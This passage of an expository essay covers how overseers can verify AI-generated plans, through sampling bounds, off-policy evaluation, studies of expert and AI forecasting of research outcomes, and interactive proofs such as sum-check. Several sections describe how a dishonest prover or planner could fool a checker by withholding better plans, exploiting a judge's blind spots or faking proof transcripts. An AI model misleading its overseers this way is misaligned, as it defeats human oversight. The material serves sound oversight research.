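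A checker can't find every flaw by looking at one action at a time. In one of the team's examples, a robot can reach the goal directly from either of two neighbouring states. If its policy is always to step to the other state first, it goes back and forth forever. Yet if costs don't matter, each of those steps is part of some successful plan, because the robot could go directly to the goal afterwards.

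The team generated test states by random walks and then tried to improve on the policy's plans. It also used special tests for worlds where every action can be undone. If a robot in such a world wanders away from a state it can solve, it can retrace its steps, so a plan always exists. These methods were effective at finding bugs in the neural policies on standard planning problems. As with software tests, finding no bug is only weak evidence that there are none.

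These experiments all used deterministic actions, so the team could calculate a policy's cost by running it once. With random actions, a critic has to show that the alternative's value is high and that the original policy's value is lower. In the pneumonia example, this takes a few lines of arithmetic (0.72 for test-and-match against 0.48 for the plain antibiotic). In a large model with a compact description, a weak verifier cannot in general compute either value, so the better plan alone may not convince it.

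### When "good enough" is enough

An overseer who only needs to know that a plan meets a threshold doesn't have to compare it with every alternative. A hospital that requires a cure rate of 70% can accept test-and-match without checking whether a better policy reaches 73%. In compact models, this replaces a coNP^PP-complete question with a PP-complete one. For a finite plan in a hidden world with no time limit, it replaces an undecidable question with a decidable one.

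An overseer can also use the rough upper bound from an imaginary agent who sees the hidden state to limit how much they could gain by searching for a better plan. In an explicit POMDP with a polynomial horizon, a checker can calculate this bound quickly. A doctor who could see which of the 200 illnesses a patient had could cure them all, so the prescription that cures 199 is within 0.005 of the best, even though checking whether it is optimal may be very hard. But the bound can also be nearly useless. If a thief gets one try at a safe with 1,000 equally likely combinations, knowing the combination would guarantee success, while the best real plan succeeds once in a thousand.

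A threshold gives less protection against a prover who withholds a better plan. Suppose the hospital asks only for a cure rate of 45%, and an adviser paid by the maker of the antibiotic recommends giving it to everyone. The plan passes with 48%. The upper bound of 80% means that a better plan may exist, but it does not show that the adviser left one out. A rival who mentions the blood test can show that a better plan was left out, using the two successful runs that establish 72%.

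## Can trial runs, past data or expert judgement replace a certificate?

The best reply to the hardness theorems is that a checker with a faithful simulator doesn't need a certificate. The checker can run the plan many times with fresh random numbers and average the results. This works for any policy that a computer can carry out quickly, however many states the model has.

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the number of runs he needs. Suppose that each rollout earns between 0 and 1, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. If v is the plan's value and v̂ is the average of N independent rollouts, then

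P(|v̂ − v| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

To keep this probability at or below δ, the checker needs

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence requires N = ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 rollouts. N does not depend on the number of states, and a longer horizon only makes each rollout take longer. For the medical record with 40 yes-or-no entries and a year of weekly decisions, one rollout updates 40 entries 52 times. All the rollouts take about 38 million updates, plus the work of choosing the actions. A full value table would need about 57 trillion values.

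This is consistent with the PP-completeness of plan evaluation, which concerns exact thresholds. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many rollouts, so sampling cannot settle cases very close to the threshold. But a hospital that wants a cure rate of 70% can run 15,000 rollouts and accept a policy if the average is at least 71%. The test then has at least a 95% chance of accepting any policy whose true cure rate is 72% or more, and at least a 95% chance of rejecting any policy whose true rate is 70% or less. It is complete and sound except for policies between those two rates, which it may accept or reject.

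The checker must draw the random numbers himself. A list of 15,000 successful rollouts from the prover would prove little, because the prover could have run the plan a million times and left out the failures. The checker also needs more rollouts if he tests many plans and keeps the one with the highest average, since some plans will score well by luck. For 1,000 plans, about 53,000 rollouts of each make all the estimates accurate to within 0.01 at once, with 95% confidence. The number needed per plan grows so slowly that 192,000 would be enough for 2^50 plans. But nobody could run that many plans, so it is still hard to show by sampling that no better plan exists.

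### Disasters too rare to appear

An error of 0.01 is acceptable in an estimated cure rate, but too large for a hospital that allows liver failure in fewer than one patient in a thousand. If the probability of disaster in each rollout is p, the chance of seeing no disaster in n rollouts is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n rollouts without a disaster, the checker can therefore be 95% confident that the risk is below 3/n. He needs about 3,000 such rollouts for a limit of one in a thousand, and about 3 million for one in a million.

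Safe plans can fail this test too. A plan with a risk of one in 2,000, half the hospital's limit, produces at least one disaster in 3,000 runs with probability 78%. The checker has to allow a few disasters and use many more runs to accept such plans reliably. A simulator may be able to provide those runs, but no hospital can treat millions of extra patients to test a plan.

Sometimes a checker can make disasters more common in the simulation and correct for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a disaster requires two independent faults, each with probability 0.001. If the simulator makes each fault happen half the time, a quarter of the runs end in disaster. The checker gives each of these runs a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004, and gets the right answer of 0.25 × 0.000004, or one in a million. A few hundred runs are enough for a rough estimate, but the checker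 has to know which faults to make common. If another fault nobody thought of can cause the same disaster, the altered simulation is no better at finding it. The prover could name the faults for the checker, but a dishonest prover could leave out the most dangerous one.

### When the simulator is slightly wrong

Rollouts estimate a plan's value in the simulator, which may differ from its value in the world. Suppose that at each step, the simulator's probability for any event is wrong by at most 0.001. The standard bound adds up these errors, so over 1,000 steps the probability of final success could be wrong by up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. This bound rules nothing out, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A more careful calculation, based on the chance that the simulator and the world agree at every step, gives a maximum error of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63.

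The error can be that large. Suppose a flood defence needs a pump to work for 1,000 hours. The simulated pump never breaks, but the real one breaks with probability 0.001 each hour. The plan always succeeds in the simulator, but only with probability 0.37 in the world. If a crew can quickly replace a broken pump, the same mistake in the simulator hardly matters.

More rollouts would only give a more precise estimate of how the plan performs in the simulator, which is different from how it performs in reality. The standard bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 over 1,000 steps only if the simulator's error at each step is at most 0.00001. By the 3/n rule, ruling out even one unmodelled fault of that frequency with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 real steps in which the fault never occurs.

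Searching for a good plan makes the problem worse, because a planner that tries many plans in the same simulator tends to favour those that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. For example, it will leave out the spare pump to save money, since the simulated pump never breaks.

### Records of other people's decisions

Past records show how the real world responded to people's actions, so a checker might use them instead of a simulator. But the people in the records were usually following other plans. Suppose they chose between two actions at random at each step, and the new plan is a fixed sequence of 30 actions. The probability that a record matches the plan is 2^−30, or about one in a billion. Importance sampling can give matching records more weight, but only if there are some. A plan that departs from past practice in only one or two places is much easier to evaluate.

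A checker can also use the logs to build a model. In *Statistical Tractability Of Off-policy Evaluation Of History-dependent Policies In POMDPs*, Zhang and Jiang show how much difference this makes. In a version of their example, an agent chooses left or right 31 times, and only the last choice counts, earning 1 for left and 0 for right. One policy always goes left, so its value is 1. Another goes left 30 times and then right, so its value is 0. The policies make the same choices after any history that contains a right turn, so a method that only uses their choices in recorded situations cannot distinguish them until a log begins with 30 left turns. With random past behaviour, this again happens about once in a billion logs. Anyone who knows the rules of this world can evaluate both policies by simulating each once.

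Zhang and Jiang prove that a simple method based on models needs far fewer logs under certain assumptions. The checker starts with a list of candidate models that includes the true one. He removes those in which observations reveal too little about the hidden state, picks the remaining model that makes the logs most probable, and simulates the new policy in it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

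H² × C² × K × √(ln(m/δ) / n),

where H is the horizon, m is the number of candidate models and n is the number of logs. C is larger when observations reveal less about the hidden state. K is larger when the new policy leads to situations in which the old data did not test the model well. Four times as many logs halve this bound, and doubling the horizon means that the checker needs 16 times as many logs for the same guarantee. The exponential dependence on the horizon disappears if C and K stay moderate.

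Hospital records may not meet the assumptions. Doctors usually consider a patient's whole history, and the proof then requires each single observation to be informative about the hidden illness. If only a series of later observations reveals the illness, the proof requires that past decisions depended on the current observation alone. Zhang and Jiang conjecture that the problem is intractable when doctors use the history and only a series of observations is informative. Their results also assume that past decisions depended only on what is in the records. If doctors gave the stronger drug to patients who looked very ill but did not record their appearance, the drug may seem worse than it is.

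A candidate model can also predict every observation correctly but describe the hidden states differently from the real world. Zhang and Jiang give an example where this happens and the method again needs exponentially many logs. They recover a guarantee for cases where observations are informative in every candidate model and past decisions ignored the history.

### Outcomes that are hard to score and plans that happen once

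A rollout is useful only if someone can tell whether it succeeded. Suppose a simulator runs a city's budget plan and produces 50 pages of accounts each time, and an accountant has to decide whether the city is solvent. He would have to read 920,000 pages to check 18,400 rollouts, which give a margin of error of 0.01. If he reads only 300 sets of accounts, the margin grows to about 0.08.

Reading more accounts would not correct the accountant's mistakes. If he passes every solvent city and one in five insolvent ones, a plan that succeeds half the time will appear to succeed 60% of the time. A planner who knows which failures he overlooks can also choose a plan that fails only in those ways.

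The only full trial of the five-year tuberculosis programme is to carry it out. With one run, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of error of 1.36 for a value between 0 and 1. The city can test parts of the plan, for example by sending one van to one district for a month to see how many people come. It can also look at what happened in other cities. Neither would show how likely a resistant strain is to spread in this city over five years.

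Even the final result would be weak evidence about who was right. Suppose supporters gave the programme an 80% chance of reaching its target and critics gave it 40%. If it reaches the target, the odds that the supporters' estimate was the better one only double. A long record of forecasts would be more informative, because anyone can check whether a department that rated 100 plans at 80% saw about 80 of them succeed. But that record measures the department's judgement, and it is evidence about the new plan only if that plan resembles the old ones.

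### Scoring research ideas before and after the work

Research proposals are a convenient test of expert judgement because each is a plan with an uncertain result that other people can carry out within months. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics, spent an average of 103 hours on it, and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the AI system, wrote 181 reviews. In an earlier study, similar reviewers had scored the same ideas before anyone carried them out.

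The table gives the average scores from 1 to 10, and the correlation between the scores before and after the work.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Correlation | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
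| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI system's ideas fell significantly more in score than the human ideas on all four measures. They ended up with lower scores, although this final difference is not statistically significant with so few ideas. For a checker who has to judge a single plan, the correlations between early and later scores matter more. The human ideas' average effectiveness score stayed almost the same, but the reviewers' early scores barely predicted which of those ideas would turn out to be effective. None of the eight correlations differs significantly from zero. However, the samples are too small to rule out a moderate correlation, and the later scores are also opinions, which vary between reviewers and so weaken any correlation.

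Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed. Once they saw results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Changes to the ideas explain little of the gap. The researchers made about three changes per project, all to experimental details. In six of the AI system's projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded these projects.

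### Predicting which idea will win

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked which of two research ideas would do better on a set of standard tests, a question with a more objective answer. They took the pairs and the results from published papers. For each of 45 pairs, five experts predicted the winner, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. On average, the experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, so agreement was no sign that they were right. Even the best expert on each topic, whom the team picked after seeing the results, reached only 60%.

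An AI system did better. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585, whereas GPT-4.1 with the same tool but without this training reached about 52%. On 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, the trained system got 21 right (63.6%), though random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

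The system may partly rely on superficial features of the descriptions. Wen and colleagues tested 289 possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas. The system's average accuracy was 81.3% when the shortcut favoured the better idea and 68.5% when it favoured the worse one. The system is also a black box, so it gives users no reasons they could check.

An accuracy of 77% is useful for choosing what to try first, but not enough to certify a plan. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals would work, and a judge is right about 77% of both the good proposals and the bad ones. The judge approves 77 good proposals and 207 bad ones, so only 27% of the approved proposals would work.

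Later work has studied machine-learning programs, where a judge can read the code. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models given a report on the data picked the better of two solutions in 61.5% of 18,438 comparisons. The team then built an agent that makes predictions first and runs programs to verify them. It reached good solutions six times faster than agents that did not predict. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller, specially trained models can match or beat the leading general ones at comparing research ideas, but does not test how much they would help researchers choose.

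In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) also asked models to predict the size of the effect. AI systems proposed and made 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds. Five recent models then predicted each new score from the idea, the old code and the changes to it. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the 269 usable ideas, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results. They accounted for 94% of the variation for detecting toxic comments but 39% for identifying dog breeds. All five models underestimated large changes in score.

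Bansal and colleagues estimate that choosing the idea Opus 5.5 rates highest from many would achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain, if the model's errors are normally distributed. They conclude that predictions can help researchers decide which experiments to run but cannot yet replace running them. These plans are also unusually easy to judge, since the model has the complete code and the outcome is a single number.

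### Knowing when a trial is necessary

An expert with low accuracy can still help if he knows which of his predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts answered about 20% correctly, and 15 AI models scored between 14% and 26%. The experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% when they considered prediction impossible and about 80% when they considered it very feasible. The models also rated feasibility, but their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

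The study's models include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer ones may be better at recognising their limits. For now, the result suggests that an expert can be more useful for deciding which plans need a trial than for predicting its outcome. But even 80% is far too low to support a claim that the chance of disaster is below one in a thousand.

Plans that depend on how people behave may be no easier to judge. In *Edustories* (2026), education experts and AI models predicted how real classroom cases had turned out, for example whether a success had lasted. The experts' accuracy ranged from 57% to 64%, and the models' from 46% to 58%.

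A planner might know more about a plan than it writes down. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested this with six AI models that read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments. For each experiment, the model that proposed it also set a threshold for the result and stated the probability of passing it. The forecasts were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower is better. The planners scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often the other experiments had passed. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written proposals, did about as well as the planner.

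The planners were also not clearly good at choosing among their own proposals. Their top choice out of five was the one AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. However, there was no clear evidence that choosing this way was better than taking the proposal the model had written first. All the judges in this study were AI models, so human experts might have valued different experiments.

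Planners can also be too optimistic. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), an AI agent predicted a range for each program's score before testing it. The score fell within that range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version of the agent, and in most versions, most misses were below the range. The agent's forecasts did not improve with experience within a run.

Records of related trials can improve predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. When language models had knowledge drawn from past experiments in the same setting, the rank correlation between their predictions and the results of new experiments rose by 0.27. Planners can do better still if they see each result before choosing the next step. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same research problems and the same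 limit on computing time. Opus 5.5 reached the best experts' scores about 2.3 times as fast, measured in computing time. However, the team designed the tasks to give quick feedback, which many plans lack.

The planners in these research experiments also had little reason to mislead the judges. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, asked for plausible, good-faith proposals even when they wanted changes that would lower the score. When Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the worse ideas, their system was not easily misled. But an adversary could search for proposals that such a system overrates, just as one could with the neural networks that check plans.

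## What can an interactive proof certify about a plan?

Trial runs in a simulator give a plan's value only to within a margin of error. A verifier who can also question the planner can sometimes confirm the exact value, even when there is no short proof he could check. In this protocol, called an interactive proof, the planner is the single untrusted prover, and the verifier uses random challenges to catch false claims.

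*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) describes a simple interactive proof about two networks, which we can picture as road maps with 20 numbered junctions each. The prover claims that the networks have different layouts, so that no renumbering of the junctions turns one map into the other. No known kind of short certificate works for every true claim of this sort.

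The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of two maps, renumbers its junctions at random, shows the result to the prover, and asks which map it came from. If the layouts differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the renumbered map is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover has to guess. A prover who falsely claims that the layouts differ answers 20 such questions correctly with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million.

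A problem belongs to the class IP if it has a protocol of this kind with a polynomial-time verifier. The verifier must accept a true claim with probability above 2/3 when the prover follows the protocol, and its probability of accepting a false claim must be below 1/3 whatever the prover does. Repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict can make both error probabilities as small as needed.

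### The sum-check protocol on a three-bit plan

A verifier can check the value of a plan with the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n values to a single calculation at a random point. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) credits the protocol to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan.

Take the one-step plan that succeeds if "x1, or both x2 and x3" is true, where chance sets the three bits. Its value is 5/8, and the prover wants to show that exactly five of the eight outcomes are successes. Both parties first turn the formula into a polynomial. They replace "not x" with 1 − x, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which here gives

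x1 + (1 − x1)x2x3.

The polynomial equals 1 for every outcome that makes the formula true and 0 for every other outcome, so its sum over the eight outcomes is 5. It also has values at points such as x1 = 2, which describe no possible outcome but give the verifier many more places to test the prover. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, so only remainders after division by 97 count, and −1 is the same as 96. The number of outcomes that make a formula true is between 0 and 8, so two different sums cannot have the same remainder.

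In the first round, the prover leaves x1 as a variable X and adds up the polynomial over the four settings of x2 and x3. Three settings give X, and the one in which both bits are 1 gives X + (1 − X) = 1, so the prover sends the line 3X + 1. The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 4, add up to the claimed sum of 5. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 96, in this case 2, where the line equals 7. The prover must now prove that the polynomial, with x1 fixed at 2, adds up to 7 over the settings of x2 and x3. The next two rounds handle x2 and x3 the same way.

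| Round | Claimed sum | Prover's line | Verifier's check | Random challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3X + 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 − X | 4 + 3 = 7 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 − 5X | 2 + (−3) = −1 | 3 | −13 |

No open variables remain after the third round, so the verifier can check the last claim himself. He puts 2, 5 and 3 into the original polynomial and gets 2 + (1 − 2) × 5 × 3 = −13. This matches the claim, so he accepts.

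With three bits, he could more easily have checked all eight outcomes. With 100 bits, a full check would cover 2^100 outcomes, while the protocol takes 100 rounds. The prover's messages also get longer in realistic cases. A variable that appears in 30 clauses can have degree 30, so the prover sends a polynomial with up to 31 coefficients instead of a linear one.

### Why a false sum rarely survives

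Suppose the prover claims that six outcomes are successes. It can't send the true line, 3X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. It might instead send 4X + 1, whose values add up to 6. Two different lines cross at most once, even modulo a prime, and these two cross at 0. Any other challenge from the verifier leaves the prover with another false claim to defend.

With the same challenges as before, 4X + 1 gives 9 at the point 2, where the true value is 7. The prover might continue with X + 4, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. At the challenge 5, this polynomial also gives 9, but the true value is −1. The prover might then send 5X + 2, which gives 17 at the challenge 3. The verifier evaluates the original polynomial at the three challenges, gets −13 instead of 17, and rejects.

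The prover escapes detection only if one of the three challenges falls on the point where its line crosses the true one. The chance of that is at most 1/97 in each round, so the false claim survives with probability at most 3/97, or about 3.1%. A larger prime lowers this bound, to about 10^−18 for 2^61 − 1.

*A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) gives the usual general bound as the number of rounds times the degree, divided by the size of the number system. The result depends on how "degree" is defined. The product x1x2x3 has total degree 3, which would give a bound of 9/97, but its degree in each variable is only 1. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) states the bound using the degree in each variable, which gives the 3/97.

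The verifier must also reject any message whose degree is too high, as *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) specifies. Without this rule, the prover could open with 3X + 2 − X^96. Modulo 97, X^96 equals 1 for every X except 0, so this polynomial agrees with the true line everywhere except at 0. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 4, which add up to the false sum of 6. The verifier would fail to detect the false sum for 96 of the 97 possible first challenges.

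It is just as important that the prover send its polynomial before it learns the challenge. If the prover knows in advance that the first challenge will be 2, it can send 35X + 34. The values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 69, which add up to 103, or 6 modulo 97. The value at 2 is 104, or 7 modulo 97, which is the true value. The prover can then answer honestly in the remaining rounds, and the verifier will accept the false claim that six outcomes are successes.

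A written record of the conversation is therefore not a certificate. Someone who reads it later can check every sum but can't tell whether the prover knew the challenges when it chose its lines. Only the person who picked the challenges, or someone who trusts that person, has reason to believe the claim.

### Exact values in a written model

Chang and colleagues recall that researchers once believed interactive proofs could not cover all of coNP. Lund and colleagues then showed that interactive proofs cover the whole polynomial hierarchy, and Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. This means that any claim a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, has an interactive proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check.

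Evaluating a loop-free plan in a compact model is PP-complete, and PP lies inside PSPACE. A prover can therefore certify the exact value of any such plan, including the differences of 2^−100 that no amount of sampling could reveal. The outcomes do not have to be equally likely. For the test-and-match policy for pneumonia, let b be 1 if the illness is bacterial, t be 1 if the test is right and c be 1 if the matching drug works. The polynomial

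(4 + 2b)(1 + 8t)(2 + 6c)tc

multiplies the probabilities, in tenths, and counts only the runs in which the test is right and the drug works. Its sum over the eight cases is 10 × 9 × 8 = 720, and dividing by 1,000 gives the value of 0.72. The parties need a prime above 1,000, such as 1,009.

For a year of weekly decisions about a patient described by 40 yes-or-no entries, one run takes 2,080 yes-or-no values to write down. The verifier would need at least that many rounds, and more if expressing the policy takes extra variables. That many rounds would be laborious for a person but easy for a computer, whereas the sum itself has at least 2^2,080 terms.

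Interactive proofs can also certify some claims that no better plan exists. By answering a verifier's questions, a prover can establish that no loop-free plan of limited size beats a threshold in a compact model, or that no history-dependent policy beats one in an explicit POMDP with a polynomial horizon, because both problems are in PSPACE. Interactive proofs cannot go beyond PSPACE, so they can't cover all compact MDPs with an unlimited horizon unless PSPACE equals EXP, and they can't cover the undecidable problems at all.

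Like a written certificate, an interactive proof covers only the model, so a prover can honestly certify the value of 0.72 even if the polynomial overstates the accuracy of the hospital's blood test.

### The prover's work

For a plan with 100 random bits, the prover's first message depends on two sums of 2^99 outcomes each. The theorem holds despite this much computation because the definition of IP puts no limit on the prover's computing power, but no actual planner could do it. Interaction makes the plan's value easy to check but no easier to compute, so a planner that does not know the exact value has no value to certify.

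Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum developed doubly-efficient interactive proofs, which an ordinary computer can carry out as prover. The honest prover needs only polynomial time, and the verifier needs much less. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) states the costs for a computation written as a circuit with a regular structure, S gates and depth D, where depth is the length of the longest chain of gates. The prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time grows roughly with the length of the input plus D, apart from factors that depend on the logarithm of S. The verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ, and its work is proportional to σ.

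Such protocols suit large computations that can run mostly in parallel. For a year of weekly decisions, the value table for the 40-entry medical record has about 57 trillion values in only 52 layers. If each state has few possible successors, a data centre could fill in the table, and the verifier's work would depend mainly on the number of layers. For a 100-entry record, even the prover could not fill in the table.

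A verifier can also have the prover run his simulations. Suppose he wants 3 million rollouts to look for a rare disaster. After receiving the plan, he picks a random seed and sends it to the prover. The prover generates all the random numbers from that seed by a fixed rule, runs the simulations, and proves that it ran them correctly. The rollouts are independent, so the computation's depth comes from the 52 weeks and hardly grows with the number of rollouts. The prover can't leave out failures, but the result still has sampling error and relies on the rule producing numbers that are random enough.

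The prover must also be able to produce the proof. According to Chen and colleagues, Amit, Goldwasser and others introduced "self-proving models", AI systems that learn to give an answer together with an interactive proof that it is correct. The work on self-proving models concerns computations that already have interactive proofs.

Cryptographers can remove the conversation between prover and verifier by having the prover calculate each challenge itself. The prover applies a hash function, a fixed scrambling procedure, to everything it has sent so far. Its messages then form a short string that anyone can check later. Some strings would pass the check even for a false claim, but a prover has to find one by trial and error. This takes about a hundred attempts modulo 97, but with a large enough prime it should take more than any computer can make, provided the hash function has no exploitable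 pattern. Chen and colleagues note that related systems for checking NP statements, known as SNARKs, are already widely used.

These strings come close to being short certificates for any plan that can feasibly be evaluated. They do not contradict the hardness results, because they are sound only against provers with limited computing time, while a true certificate must be sound against every possible string. Cryptographers call such a system an argument rather than a proof.

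### A judge who cannot answer about the point (2, 5, 3)

At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at a random point. This is easy if he has a formula for success. But suppose the three bits describe whether a treatment causes nausea, insomnia and dizziness, and the plan succeeds if the patient would consider the treatment worthwhile. The verifier can ask the patient about any of the eight combinations, but not about a point such as nausea 2, insomnia 5 and dizziness 3.

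The verifier can calculate the value at that point from the eight ordinary answers, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Each answer is multiplied by a weight, which is the product of one number for each side effect. The number for nausea is 2 if the combination includes it and −1 if not; likewise, insomnia gives 5 or −4, and dizziness gives 3 or −2. If the patient's answers match the formula "x1, or both x2 and x3", the weighted sum is 30 − 20 − 24 + 16 − 15 = −13, the same value as before. None of the eight weights is zero, so changing any answer changes the result, and the verifier has to ask about every combination. With 40 side effects, that would be 1.1 trillion questions.

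The polynomial that fits all the answers is a low-degree extension of the patient's judgement. Sum-check fails without such an extension, but *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that earlier work showed IP = PSPACE still holds relative to an oracle if the parties can also query the oracle's low-degree extension.

Chang and colleagues prove that, for a typical oracle, every other interactive proof fails too. They consider an oracle whose answers are chosen by independent coin tosses and then stay fixed. The prover claims that the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of questions of a given length. A computer with a small memory can check this by asking all those questions in turn and counting the "yes" answers.

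Suppose there are about a million questions and the verifier has time to ask 1,000. On average, he asks each question with a probability of about 0.1%, so there is at least one that he asks no more often than that. Suppose also that the true count is odd and an honest prover convinces him of this with a probability above 2/3. Changing the oracle's answer to that one question makes the count even. A dishonest prover can still give the same replies as before, and the verifier will notice the change only if he asks that question. He therefore accepts the false claim that the count is odd with a probability above 0.66, but a sound verifier must accept a false claim with a probability below 1/3. The full proof extends this argument to all verifiers and almost all oracles.

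A second result in the paper bears more directly on safety. It concerns the claim that, when some of the questions are divided into about a million groups of 20, no group has 20 "yes" answers. A "yes" can represent the failure of a certain defence, and a group can represent the defences that must all fail for a disaster to happen. A single group with 20 "yes" answers refutes the claim. But for almost all oracles, no interactive proof works for every claim of this kind, because coNP is no longer inside IP.

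Chang and colleagues found that a slight change in the definition avoids the problem. In their class IPP, the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2. IPP equals PSPACE for every oracle. But the two probabilities may differ by an exponentially small amount, in which case the conversation would give the verifier almost no evidence about whether the claim is true.

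### Does the limit apply to human judgement?

A result relativises if it still holds when all parties can query the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reasoning is that an overseer's judgement is an oracle, so nobody can put it into the polynomial.

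This is a heuristic, and it may be too strict. A random oracle has no patterns for a protocol to exploit, but a patient's responses might. For example, a patient who tolerates nausea and insomnia together will probably tolerate nausea alone. Chang and colleagues presented their theorem as evidence against relying too much on results about random oracles, since IP and PSPACE differ relative to almost all of them but are equal without an oracle.

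A developer could also train a neural network to predict the patient's answers. The network is a written formula, so a prover could certify the average score the network gives a plan. The heuristic would not prevent this proof, but the proof would establish only the network's score. A planner that had found a plan the network overrates could still supply a valid proof of that high score.

The oracle can also stand for the outside world. The polynomial can include a formula for how a river responds to rain, but the real river can only be observed, and an observer can check only what actually happens.

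### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Interactive proofs run into difficulty when a computation uses an oracle, even if the prover can easily do the whole computation. Chen and colleagues report that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no relativising interactive proofs exist for all computations. Suppose the oracle is an expert who must approve all 1,000 parts of a plan for it to pass, and who would reject one of them. The prover reports 1,000 approvals. A verifier who asks the expert about 50 randomly chosen parts has a 5% chance of finding the lie. To be sure of finding it, the verifier must ask about all 1,000 parts and so saves no work.

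One response is to add a second prover that argues against the first. Chen and colleagues instead keep a single prover and restrict the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its result. (Later questions may change if they depend on earlier answers.) A verifier can then rely on spot checks, because a prover must falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers to change the result.

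In their simplest protocol for robust computations, the prover carries out the whole computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier a short hash of the record. It then uses a cryptographic argument to show that it has a record matching the hash, and that the computation accepts the plan if the recorded answers are right. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The prover can't alter them at this stage without breaking the hash function. The verifier asks the oracle the same questions and rejects if any answer differs.

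If more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are false, the probability that all 2/ε spot checks miss them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below e^−2, or about 14%. If fewer are false, robustness means they don't affect the verdict. For ε = 0.01, the verifier makes 200 spot checks, whether the record contains 10,000 answers or 10 million. With 1,000 spot checks, enough false answers to affect the verdict would go unnoticed less than once in 20,000 times, assuming the cryptography holds.

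The team also gives protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. These need more questions to the expert if the wording of some questions depends on earlier answers. With d levels of dependence, the number of questions grows roughly as d/ε. If a doctor judges the patient's condition every week and each judgement affects the next treatment, a year has 52 levels. The verifier's computing time grows with ε times the number of answers in the record, so a very robust computation needs few questions to the expert but more calculation.

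A verifier doesn't need the protocol if the verdict is a simple count of separate judgements, as with the accountant and the simulated budgets, because he can sample the judgements himself. The protocol is more useful when the judgements feed into a long calculation, such as one in which each one determines the next question.

### Oracles with a simple structure

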